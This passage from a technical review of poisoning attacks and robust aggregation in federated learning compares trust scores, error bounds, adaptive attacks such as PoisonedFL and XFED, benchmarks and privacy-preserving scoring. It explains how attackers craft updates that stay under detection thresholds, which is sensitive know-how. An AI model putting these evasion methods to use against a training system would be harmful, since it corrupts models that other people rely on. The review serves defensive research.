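If all three hold, the server receives the same numbers in both cases. Any formula applied to those numbers gives the same score, so the server will either admit the attacker or reject the honest node. A longer record doesn't help, because the attacker can imitate all of it.

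A hostile node that behaves exactly like an honest one still does harm, because it makes the server fit data that doesn't exist. Suppose 80 hospitals have data that favours a parameter value of 0, and 20 others send updates that favour 10. Each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from the value its data favours. If the 20 are honest, the average, 2, minimises the average loss across all 100 hospitals. If they made their patients up, the best value is 0, and a server that accepts their updates harms the patients of the other 80.

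Karimireddy and colleagues tested an even simpler imitation, the mimic attack, in which all hostile nodes copy one honest node. They used 25 nodes, 5 of them hostile, and gave different nodes different MNIST digits. Accuracy was 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, but 93% under plain averaging. The copies overrepresented one node's data, which affects rules based on a typical update much more than it affects averaging.

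Each premise can fail, and it takes a different kind of evidence to break each one.

The first fails if the server has information besides the updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a root dataset, and its method then needs only one honest node. In the hospital example, however, this dataset would settle the matter only if it included patients like those the 20 hospitals claim to have. A health authority's credential confirming a hospital's speciality might help more.

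The second premise fails if honest nodes cannot differ much, for instance because a coordinator distributed the data at random. It can also fail towards the end of training if the model is large enough to fit every honest node's data at once. Honest updates then shrink towards zero, and a node that keeps sending large updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the true optimum despite hostile nodes, if there are few enough of them.

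The third fails if a node can't freely choose what it sends. Secure hardware can prove that the node ran the proper training program on readings from its own sensors. An attacker then has to stage the unusual data in the physical world, which is harder than making up numbers but still possible.

### How large the unavoidable error is

The same argument gives a lower bound on the error. In the hospital example, a server that can't tell the two cases apart should choose 1, halfway between 0 and 2. Its loss is 0.5 above the minimum in either case, and any other choice gives a higher loss in one of them.

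Karimireddy and colleagues generalise this. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of hostile nodes and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. Let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on how much honest nodes differ, measured as the average squared distance between one honest node's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training method there is then a case in which

$$\text{excess loss} \ \ge\ \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{8\mu}$$

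(The paper has 4 instead of 8, apparently because a factor of one half was dropped in the last step. The theorem doesn't specify the constant.) With $\delta=0.2$, $\zeta^2=20$ and $\mu=1$, the formula gives 0.5, as in the example. The error grows in proportion to the hostile fraction and to the differences between honest nodes, and it disappears only if one of the two is zero. Neither more rounds nor any reputation the server computes from the updates reduces it.

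Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that differences between nodes also lower the number of attackers a server can survive. They allow the differences to grow with the gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\rVert^2 \ \le\ G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest nodes, $F_i$ the loss at node $i$ and $F$ the average honest loss. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B$ how fast disagreement grows away from it. With $f$ hostile nodes among $n$, no method can guarantee any accuracy unless

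$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and below that limit the worst-case excess loss is still at least

$$\frac{\delta\,G^2}{8\mu\,\big(1-(2+B^2)\,\delta\big)}, \qquad \delta=\frac{f}{n}$$

The limit on the fraction of hostile nodes falls from one half at $B=0$ to one quarter at $B^2=2$. With 20 hostile nodes among 100, the minimum loss is three times as large at $B^2=2$ as at $B^2=0$, and 30 times as large at $B^2=2.9$. At $B^2=3$ no guarantee holds, even though 80% of the nodes are honest.

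The proof shows how an honest majority can be too small. Suppose 25 of 100 nodes send updates that pull the parameter strongly towards 0, and another 25 pull it just as strongly towards some distant value. The other 50 are honest but have little influence, because their loss hardly changes with the parameter. One of the two strong groups is hostile, and the server can't tell which. Although 75 nodes are honest either way, the result depends almost entirely on two groups of equal size, and the distant value can be as far away as the attacker likes.

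In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest nodes each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine hostile nodes reversed their updates. The server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the nodes were hostile. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that other rules would also fail.

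These bounds describe the worst case, and results on real data may be better. They also assume that the server learns only from the updates, so a server that also has a root dataset or checks identities can do better.

### What unusual nodes lose in practice

Honest nodes can lose out even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 honest nodes, making each digit rarer than the one before and giving different digits to different nodes. They also tried a remedy called bucketing, in which the server randomly pairs the updates, averages each pair and applies its rule to the averages. These are the accuracies:

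| Rule | Without bucketing | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With Krum and the two medians, the model learned only the two or three most common digits, because these rules treated the nodes with rare digits as outliers. The figures still look tolerable because the test images were evidently just as unbalanced. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the average but discards none, did not reduce accuracy on the rare digits. This is the best evidence here for capping updates rather than rejecting them, at least when the server can find a suitable cap.

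Bucketing helps because an average of two updates is less extreme than either, so a rare node's contribution is more likely to survive. It also raised accuracy under the mimic attack, from 37% to 53% for Krum and from 64% to 79% for the median. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky draw may not make the updates any more alike, and that if every hostile update lands in a different bucket, the hostile share is multiplied by the bucket size. With pairs, 20% hostile updates can become 40% hostile averages.

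Privacy noise makes models even worse at detecting rare cases. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) had ten nodes train a model to detect network attacks, added random noise to the nodes' gradients and combined the updates with the median (*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*). Without noise, the detection rate for the worst-detected kind of attack was 75% of the rate for the best-detected kind. With the strongest noise, it was 21%, and the model found 52.5% of one rare kind, Shellcode, and only one in five examples of another, Worms.

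Tory and colleagues call this initial evidence that noise and robust aggregation together harm rare classes, but it is weak evidence about the aggregation. They used the median in all the main tests, so the results don't show how averaging would have done with the same noise. Hostile nodes made little consistent difference. With moderate noise, the ratio was 0.52 without attackers and 0.58 when 40% of the nodes flipped labels. There were also only five examples of Worms. The data was spread evenly across nodes, so the only network to see a rare attack might fare worse.

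### Scoring for fairness

*GuardFed* builds fairness between groups of people into the trust score. The server holds a root dataset, 1% of the size of the training data in the experiments, and generates synthetic records to bring it up to 5%. It trains a reference model on this data, weighting the records so that group membership and outcome are unrelated. It then scores each node by

$$s_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)\cdot e^{-\tau u_i}$$

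The first factor is FLTrust's direction score. The second depends on the unfairness $u_i$ of the node's model, which is the difference in true positive rate between two groups. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly unfairness lowers the score. Suppose two updates both have a cosine of 0.6, and $\tau=5$. A node with $u_i=0.05$ scores 0.47, while a node with $u_i=0.40$ scores 0.08 and would be excluded by a threshold of 0.3. All accepted updates count equally.

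Li and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with African-American defendants as one group and everyone else as the other. A fifth of the nodes were hostile. In the split attack, some of them swapped the group labels in their data while the rest corrupted their updates. These are the results on heterogeneous data:

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Accuracy, split attack | Gap, split attack |
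|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 65.5% | 0.15 | 54.6% | – |
| Median | 65.7% | 0.19 | 65.3% | 0.26 |
| FLTrust | 64.6% | 0.20 | 63.2% | 0.22 |
| GuardFed | 66.1% | 0.05 | 65.8% | 0.06 |

The table leaves out the gap for averaging under attack because a model that is close to guessing treats both groups alike. On COMPAS, the median and FLTrust protected accuracy, but both widened the gap between the groups even without an attack. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, with men and women as the groups, the median hardly changed the gap, but FLTrust widened it much more than on COMPAS. Without an attack, the gap on Adult was 0.06 under averaging, 0.25 under FLTrust and 0.03 under GuardFed.

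Raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 50 narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy, and at 50 the model broke down under the split attack. This is unsurprising with a fixed threshold, because at $\tau=50$ a gap of only 0.05 cuts a node's score by 92%. The method has so far been limited to tabular data and binary attributes.

Fairness between groups of people can also conflict with fairness between nodes. An honest clinic that treats almost only women may train a model that works badly for men. GuardFed would lower the clinic's score for this gap, even though the global model might need the clinic's records to work well for women.

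*FedPCA* (2025) tries to protect such nodes by separating rare data from bad labels. The server receives a loss and a dispersion score for each node and uses them to sort the nodes into three groups. Low loss with high dispersion suggests common data, and high loss with low dispersion suggests rare data. A loss that is unexpectedly high for the node's dispersion suggests wrong labels. This is more informative than a single score, which would penalise both kinds of high-loss node. But the method always fits three groups, so it may put nodes in the wrong-labels group even when all the labels are right. If the nodes compute the measurements themselves, a hostile node could also report values typical of rare data.

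## Attackers who adapt to the score, and how defences are tested

An attacker who knows how the server scores updates can treat the score as a limit to stay within. It looks for the most harmful update that the server will still accept:

$$\max_{g}\ \text{harm}(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(g)\ge\tau$$

Here $s(g)$ is the score that update $g$ would receive and $\tau$ is the lowest score the server accepts. If the server uses scores as weights, the attacker maximises harm multiplied by weight. Such an attacker passes every time, so the score no longer identifies them, but it is still useful if updates that score at least $\tau$ can do little harm.

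### How much harm still scores well

The remaining harm depends on the evidence behind the score:

| Evidence | Harm that can still score well | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from other updates | A shift about as large as the disagreement among honest nodes | More similar data, or momentum at the nodes |
| Direction relative to $g_0$ | Movement at an angle to $g_0$ | Honest nodes that agree closely with $g_0$ |
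| Loss on the server's data | Errors that the test examples don't reveal | Examples that cover more cases |
| A node's record | Attacks rare enough or late enough for the reputation to survive them | A weight that also depends on the current update |
| Identity checks | Whatever one approved node can do, times the number of identities the attacker can get | Identities that cost more |

For FLTrust, a short calculation gives a rough size. An update at an angle $\theta$ to $g_0$ gets the weight $\cos\theta$ and, after rescaling, pushes sideways by $\sin\theta$ times the length of $g_0$. Suppose 20% of nodes are hostile and all push the same way, while each honest node scores $h$ and the honest nodes' sideways movements cancel out. As a fraction of the length of $g_0$, the sideways part of the aggregate is

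$$\frac{0.2\cos\theta\sin\theta}{0.2\cos\theta+0.8h}$$

With $h=0.4$, about the average honest score that Perifanis and Pavlidis measured, no angle gives more than 0.22. With $h=0.1$, which is plausible late in training when honest updates are mostly noise, the maximum is 0.48. The attacker's maximum roughly doubles because the honest nodes score lower.

The server has a chance to correct the damage because it recomputes $g_0$ in every round. If the model has drifted and this has raised the loss on the root dataset, the new $g_0$ points partly against the drift, and updates that continue the drift lose their score. Drift that doesn't raise this loss goes uncorrected.

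Small pushes add up over many rounds only if they point the same way, as in the attack on the trimmed mean. 1,000 pushes of length 1 move the model a distance of 1,000 if they share one direction, and about 32 if their directions are random. If a defence removes 90% of every push, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction still moves the model by 100, unless honest training pulls it back.

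### Two newer attacks

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack in which hostile nodes keep pushing in the same direction from round to round. These nodes don't know the honest nodes' data or updates, or which defence is in use, so keeping the scoring formula secret would not have stopped them.

The tests added 240 fake nodes to 1,200 genuine ones, so one node in six was hostile, and the server picked a tenth of all nodes in each round. On MNIST, error under FLTrust rose from 3% to 89%. The strongest of seven older attacks had raised it only to 13%, even though five of the seven had access to every honest update. FLDetector's error rose from 5% to 90%, but older attacks had already raised it as much. The attack did the least damage to FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, shortens long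 ones and adds noise. Its error on the purchase data rose from 12% to 28%.

PoisonedFL still defeated every defence tested on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME when the number of fake nodes was 5% of the number of genuine ones. Xie and colleagues then designed two detectors to find regularities in their own attack. Both caught the original attack but failed once the attackers adjusted it. A third countermeasure, which limited how far the model could move in total, lowered the error but left it high.

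*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) drops the usual assumption that hostile nodes coordinate. In its attack, also called XFED, each hostile node uses only its own data and the global models that the server sends to all nodes. With 20% of nodes hostile, accuracy on MNIST fell by 79 percentage points under FLAME, by 12 to 15 under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and by 7 under FLTrust. Across eight set-ups and seven attacks, accuracy under FLTrust never fell by more than 12.3 points.

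Mouri and colleagues therefore recommend FLTrust to operators who can collect a root dataset, and Multi-Krum to other operators if fewer than 20% of their nodes are hostile. They also confirmed that FLTrust depends on the mix of classes in the root dataset. On the purchase data, accuracy fell from 74% to 62% as they made the mix more skewed. They object that a root dataset breaks the rule that the server stores no client data, but it doesn't if employees produce the examples.

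They tested PoisonedFL too, and their results conflict with the original ones. These are the rises in error on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

| Rule | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, tested by Mouri and colleagues | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 55 | 3 | 22 |
| Median | 56 | 38 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 55 | 51 | 51 |
| FLTrust | 54 | 6 | 9 |
| FLAME | 43 | 9 | 68 |

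The two papers report similar results for the trimmed mean, and both report serious damage under the median. Their results differ for the three rules that can exclude or down-weight a whole update. The length of training may explain this, because PoisonedFL adapts gradually to the defence and its harm accumulates. The CIFAR-10 test by Mouri and colleagues lasted only 255 rounds, whereas the MNIST runs in the original paper lasted well over 1,000. The later test also had just 50 nodes, all with similar data.

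Still, total failure is surprising for FLTrust, because if the drift ruined the model, it should also have raised the loss on the root dataset and made $g_0$ point away from the attackers' updates. Until someone runs both set-ups with the same code, it remains unclear how well FLTrust withstands a patient attacker.

### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and with both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows average accuracy when hostile nodes manipulated their updates, and the average success rate on MNIST of attacks that mainly poisoned the training data:

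| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Poisoning success, even data | Poisoning success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62% | 57% | 84% | 69% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% | 65% | 15% | 50% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 40% | 45% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 9% | 35% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 21% | 17% |

FLTrust had the highest average accuracy of all the defences against manipulated updates on both datasets, but it was less consistent against poisoned data. It blocked the most of these attacks when the nodes' data was uneven, while FLAME and Multi-Krum both blocked more when nodes had similar data. Over both datasets combined, FLTrust did not rank in the top five against poisoned data under either training algorithm, apparently because it did worse on CIFAR-10.

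Perifanis and Pavlidis found that partly poisoned updates keep a positive weight under FLTrust, whereas an attacker who manipulates an update has to make it much less harmful for it to score equally well.

The benchmark's averages are a poor guide to security because an attacker would choose whichever attack works best against the defence it faces. None of the 15 attacks was tailored to FLTrust. Some low scores may also reflect poor settings. Bucketing averaged 39% on MNIST, far below plain averaging, and FoolsGold did not run properly on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't suit the task.

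Crude attacks were surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over the defences was 71% without an attack, 50% when hostile nodes sent random noise, and 66% under the much more elaborate Min-Max attack. Fang, Cao and colleagues had found that noise did almost no harm against Krum and the median, so an attack that fails against some defences may succeed against others.

### How 50 papers tested their defences

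Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers that propose defences and found six recurring weaknesses in the tests. They then re-tested three defences to see how much the weaknesses mattered. (FEMNIST, in the table, is a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.)

| Weakness | How common | What the re-tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% used only MNIST | The same attack on the trimmed mean cost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
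| Similar data at every node | About 50% | On clothing pictures, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| Slow training | About 40% | An attack on MNIST cut accuracy from 96% to 81% with one local step per round, but from 98% to 96% with federated averaging |
| Few nodes | Only 24% simulated large numbers of devices | Defences that need regular updates from the same nodes, such as FLDetector, don't suit phones |
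| Simple attacks | About 40% | On the most uneven clothing data, a stronger attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy to 51% instead of 59% |
| Accuracy of the global model only | Only 4% reported results for individual nodes | With FEMNIST under attack, the model was 66% accurate overall but less accurate than that for most nodes |

Some of these weaknesses can make the defence look worse than it is. Slow training gives the attacker more rounds in which to do damage, and a small simulation in which 20% of nodes are hostile may exaggerate the threat to a system with millions of phones.

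How the data is divided among nodes also matters. One popular method sorts nodes into groups and gives all nodes in a group nearly the same mix of classes, so each node has many close neighbours. On the clothing pictures, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy under attack with the most uneven version of this method, but only 59% with a method that varies both the mix of classes and the amount of data from node to node.

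FLDetector did worst in the re-tests. It made no mistakes on MNIST or the clothing pictures when hostile nodes only altered their data slightly, but on FEMNIST it missed every hostile node. Khan and colleagues then wrote an attack that keeps each hostile update close to what FLDetector predicts. With 20% of nodes hostile, it made these errors:

| Data | Hostile nodes missed, one-step training | Honest nodes removed, one-step training | Hostile nodes missed, federated averaging | Honest nodes removed, federated averaging |
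|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Clothing pictures | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, the server would have expelled nearly half of the honest nodes and none of the attackers, which is worse than having no detector.

The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. It estimates the honest nodes' updates from stored records and only occasionally requests fresh ones from the nodes. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, against 92% before the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 the repaired models were 11 and 19 points below their pre-attack accuracy. FedRecover relies on another method to identify the hostile nodes. When that method missed 30% of them and wrongly removed 30% of the honest nodes, accuracy recovered to only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

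Retraining from scratch with honest nodes is simpler than FedRecover and was more accurate for the same amount of communication. It reached about 80% accuracy after 40 rounds, while FedRecover reached about 76%. FedRecover also stores every node's updates, which took about 200 GB on MNIST.

### How many hostile nodes are realistic?

Most of these experiments make about a fifth of the nodes hostile. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is far too many for large deployments. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its nodes would control 250 million phones. (Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gives them both knowledge of such systems and an interest in the answer.)

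They consider 0.1% a practical level for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, which are harder to produce because the attacker has to break into the training software. These are the accuracies they report for plain averaging:

| Data | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of nodes | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
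| Purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

This is consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one hostile node can move the average anywhere, because the node can only do so in rounds it takes part in. If the server picks 50 nodes per round from a large population and 0.01% are hostile, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile node, and honest training between those rounds can repair some of the damage.

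Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which is generous, since one hostile node in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by 10 points. They make a stronger case for simple defences. With 1% of nodes hostile, existing robust rules lost less than 1% accuracy in most settings, and capping the length of updates worked as well as more elaborate methods. A cap suits rare attackers because, with equal weights, a single hostile node among 50 can contribute at most a fiftieth of the maximum length to the average. Limiting the size of each node's dataset was similarly effective against poisoned data.

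Khan and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, later tested plain averaging on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. The attack had no effect when fewer than 2% of the users were hostile. It did serious damage at 20%, but an attacker would have to take over more than 60,000 users' devices to reach that share.

Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker needn't take over any phones, because software on a laptop can imitate them. This undermines an argument based on the difficulty of breaking into devices. But device attestation, which Google already uses, is meant to exclude such imitations. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that fake nodes may not pass these checks, and propose malware on genuine phones instead. Since their attackers don't communicate, the difficulty of coordinating thousands of phones no longer protects the server.

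The malware would still have to reach enough phones. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware, including Triada and Joker on Android, as precedents, but don't estimate what share of nodes malware could infect. They say their results refute the view that averaging is enough, but they tested hostile shares from 1% to 30%, all above the levels that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. The two sides disagree mainly about how many nodes an attacker can control, which experiments on attack strength cannot settle.

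Small consortia differ because one hospital out of five is already 20% of the nodes. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such consortia, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Xie and colleagues concede that attacks are harder in this setting, and Mouri and colleagues call coordinated attacks unrealistic.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that poisoned data was completely ineffective in small consortia, even under plain averaging. However, they studied only attacks on overall accuracy. Perifanis and Pavlidis found, with ten nodes, that poisoned data can still plant a backdoor under averaging. Contracts also don't prevent accidental faults.

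### The minimum for a convincing test

A test of a trust score should include at least:

- An attack designed against that score by someone who knows the formula, along with crude attacks such as noise and reversed updates. The headline figure should be the worst result.
- A training run of realistic length, with attackers who keep pushing in one direction. If the score uses a node's record, some attackers should first behave well.
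- Hostile shares from zero up to the point where the defence fails. For phones these should include 0.1% and 1%, and the authors should state how many nodes the server picks per round.
- A task harder than MNIST, preferably with data that real users produced and that stays divided by user.
- The share of hostile nodes missed and of honest nodes removed, and the model's accuracy for each node and each class.
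- Comparisons with plain averaging and with a simple cap on length. A method that uses a root dataset should also have to beat a model trained on that dataset alone, and should face a test in which the root data differs from the nodes' data.
- Repeated runs, and code that others can run. On CIFAR-10, published estimates of what PoisonedFL does to FLTrust currently range from 6 points of extra error to 54.

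## Scoring updates the server is not allowed to see

An update can give away the data behind it. Take a node that trains a linear model, which predicts $w\cdot x$, on a single example $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. For the squared error $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ produces the update

$$g_i = \eta\,(y - w\cdot x)\,x$$

This update is the example multiplied by a number, so a server that receives it can recover the patient record or photo up to scale. Larger batches and deeper networks mix examples together, but attackers can still sometimes reconstruct them.

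Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, but nearly every score described so far has to be computed from the individual updates. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy and robustness as fundamentally in tension.

### Masks that cancel

The standard protocol comes from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). Each pair of nodes agrees on a random number, which one node adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose nodes A, B and C want to send 11, 8 and 12, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on 37, B and C on 64, and A and C on 85.

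| Node | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | +37, +85 | 33 |
| B | 8 | −37, +64 | 35 |
| C | 12 | −64, −85 | 63 |

The messages add up to 131, which wraps around to 31, the correct sum. Each message alone was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. In practice, each pair shares a short random seed and expands it into one mask per parameter.

If C loses its connection, 64 and 85 stay in the sum. The nodes therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so the remaining nodes can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if C is only late, the server could strip the masks from C's message when it arrives. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the remedy, which is to add another private mask to every update.

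Rebuilding masks is the main overhead. If 100 of 1,000 nodes drop out, the server has to regenerate 90,000 pairwise masks, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. A later version pairs each node with only a few neighbours. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's communication and checking from the order of $N^2$ to $N\log N$ for $N$ nodes.

Suppose C is hostile and sends −49 instead of 12. Its message changes from 63 to 2, which looks no more suspicious. The server can see that the sum is now −30, but not who caused it. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any parameters under this protection.

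Even a reputation from earlier rounds is hard to use as a weight. If the server halves B's message, the masks no longer cancel and the sum is meaningless. B could halve its own update before masking it, but a hostile node wouldn't. The server can still use reputations to choose who takes part.

### Computing the score in pieces

In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. A common method splits each number into shares. To share the number 5, a node picks a random line that passes through 5 at zero, say $5+3x$, and gives three parties its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two parties can work out the line, but one alone learns nothing (in practice the arithmetic wraps around here too). Parties can add two secrets by adding their shares. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola,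 which takes three points to determine.

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, used this technique to run FLTrust without a server:

1. The nodes choose a committee of 121 at random from among themselves.
2. Each node scales its update to length 1 and rotates it, using the rotation that would put the reference update $g_0$ on the first axis. The first coordinate of the result is then the cosine with $g_0$. With $g_0=(3,4)$, for example, the update $(0,50)$ becomes $(0.8,0.6)$, and its score is 0.8.
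3. The node sends each committee member one share of every coordinate.
4. The committee checks that the hidden vector has length 1 and that its first coordinate is not negative.
5. The members compute the weighted aggregate on their shares and reveal only that.

The committee doesn't check whether the node did the rotation correctly. Any vector that passes step 4 could have come from some update, so an attacker gains nothing by cheating on the rotation that it couldn't get by choosing another update. Skipping the check saves a great deal of computation. But every node has to know $g_0$ to rotate its update, so attackers know it too.

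The multiplications in step 5 require that less than a third of the committee is hostile. If 10% of all nodes are hostile, a randomly drawn committee of 121 members breaks this limit about once in a trillion draws. Rules that use only addition need an honest majority, so a committee of 46 is enough. To tolerate 10% of honest members dropping out, the FLTrust committee needs 218 members.

Franzese and colleagues measured the time the committee needed to combine the updates. The first figure below is theirs, for 1,000 nodes and 100,000 parameters, and the other two follow from the speed ratios they report:

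| Rule | What a node sends per parameter | Committee | Processor time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up signs | 1 bit | 46 | 46 seconds |
| FLTrust | 16-bit number and a sign | 121 | about 5 minutes |
| Centred clipping | 32-bit number | 46 | about 23 minutes |

At 1,000 rounds, FLTrust would need about three days for aggregation alone. That might be acceptable for a group of banks, but not for phones. The rule that uses only signs takes the least time per round, but it needed so many more rounds that training was slower overall.

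Giskard, a system by Touat and colleagues, instead computes a median through a series of sums. Small committees ask every node whether its value is at most $p$ and secretly add up the yes answers. If more than half say yes, the median is at or below $p$. Ten such questions narrow the range about a thousandfold. Giskard is meant for networks of up to a million nodes, but with 10% of 1,000 nodes hostile, the most heavily loaded node would send and receive 392 GB to find the median of a single parameter.

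### Scoring encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. According to *Flamingo* (2023), encrypting and jointly decrypting a long vector is very resource-intensive. ShieldFL scores encrypted updates by cosine similarity. Each encrypted parameter takes up at least 6,144 bits, so an update with 100,000 parameters grows from 0.4 MB to about 77 MB.

ShieldFL splits the decryption key between two servers that are assumed not to collude. Its encryption scheme allows hidden numbers to be added but not multiplied, and computing the cosine similarity of two vectors requires multiplication. The first server therefore adds random masks to the encrypted vectors, and the second decrypts the masked vectors, multiplies them and returns an encrypted result.

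Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that this step let the second server learn the exact difference between any two updates, because both vectors carried the same mask. If the server also learned one update, perhaps from a hostile node, it could work out all the others. They note that two earlier schemes, PEFL and LSFL, also leaked information in their comparison steps.

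Their repair uses a form of encryption that can also multiply. Take the vectors $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$:

1. The first server multiplies them while they are encrypted, giving 0 and 0.8.
2. It masks the products, for example with 5 and −2, and sends them on.
3. The second server helps decrypt them, sees 5 and −1.2, and returns the total, 3.8.
4. The first server subtracts the total mask, 3, and obtains the cosine, 0.8.

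This takes two exchanges between the servers instead of four, and by the paper's figures an encrypted update shrinks from 77 MB to about 1.4 MB. Wu and colleagues say the old method couldn't have used different masks without spoiling the result, but that seems too strong, since the first server knows both masks and could subtract the extra terms while they are still encrypted.

The repaired scheme still needs two servers that don't collude and a trusted party to hand out the keys. If one server is malicious, the updates stay private but the aggregate may be wrong. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this by having the aggregator publish proofs that it computed the cosines, the exclusions and the weighted sum correctly.

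### Proving that an update is small

A node can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about its update without revealing the update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists bounded length and correct execution of a training step among the properties nodes can prove. Nodes need computing time to produce the proofs, so designers keep the statements being proved simple.

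Franzese and colleagues bound each parameter by having nodes share its binary digits separately. Four binary digits can only represent 0 to 15, so a node that proves each digit is 0 or 1 also proves the number is in that range. For a hidden digit $x$, the committee computes $x(1-x)$, which is zero only for 0 and 1. A node that shares 7 instead of 0 or 1 gets −42 and fails. To check all the digits at once, the committee multiplies each result by a random number, so that errors don't cancel, and adds them up.

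This limits each parameter rather than the length of the whole update, so an update with 100,000 parameters, each at most $\tau$ in size, can be $316\,\tau$ long. Franzese and colleagues found that their version of centred clipping withstood known attacks about as well as the original, which limits length. Both bounds still let through small pushes that always go in the same direction.

### Penalising everyone in a bad round

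Assumpcao and Villas (2024), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, leave the updates hidden and judge only the model that results from them. Each node starts with a reputation of 1. In their tests, a round worked as follows:

1. The server picks nine nodes, favouring those with good reputations. They measure the current model's loss on their own data and report it.
2. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores that model and multiplies the reputation of every node that trained in the previous round by 0.85.
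3. Otherwise it approves the model and multiplies those reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
4. The six nodes that reported the highest losses train next, and the server adds up their masked updates.

Honest nodes that train alongside an attacker also lose reputation, but they recover it in other rounds. With one attacker among 12 nodes, accuracy came close to the 80% reached without an attack, whether the attacker sent noise or reversed its updates. Plain averaging failed in both cases. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while honest nodes stayed at 0.85 or higher.

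The method depends on rounds without attackers being common. If the server picked six nodes at random, an honest node would share 45% of its rounds with an attacker if there were one, and 73% if there were two. A node's reputation falls in the long run if more than about 53% of its rounds are bad, so with two attackers the honest nodes' reputations would also fall at first, though more slowly than the attackers'. In a system that picks 50 nodes per round, with 5% of nodes hostile, 92% of rounds would include an attacker.

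Because of the same arithmetic, a participant can attack in every second round it trains in and its score will never fall below 0.85. An attacker can also raise the loss by 20% per round without triggering the penalty, because the server compares each model with the last approved one. Assumpcao and Villas left the problem of backdoors, which hardly affect average loss, to future work.

Nodes can lie about their losses as well. If one of the nine reports more than 3.25 times the usual loss, the average passes the limit, and the server cancels a good round and penalises the nodes that trained in it. In other rounds, a node can report a high loss to get picked for training.

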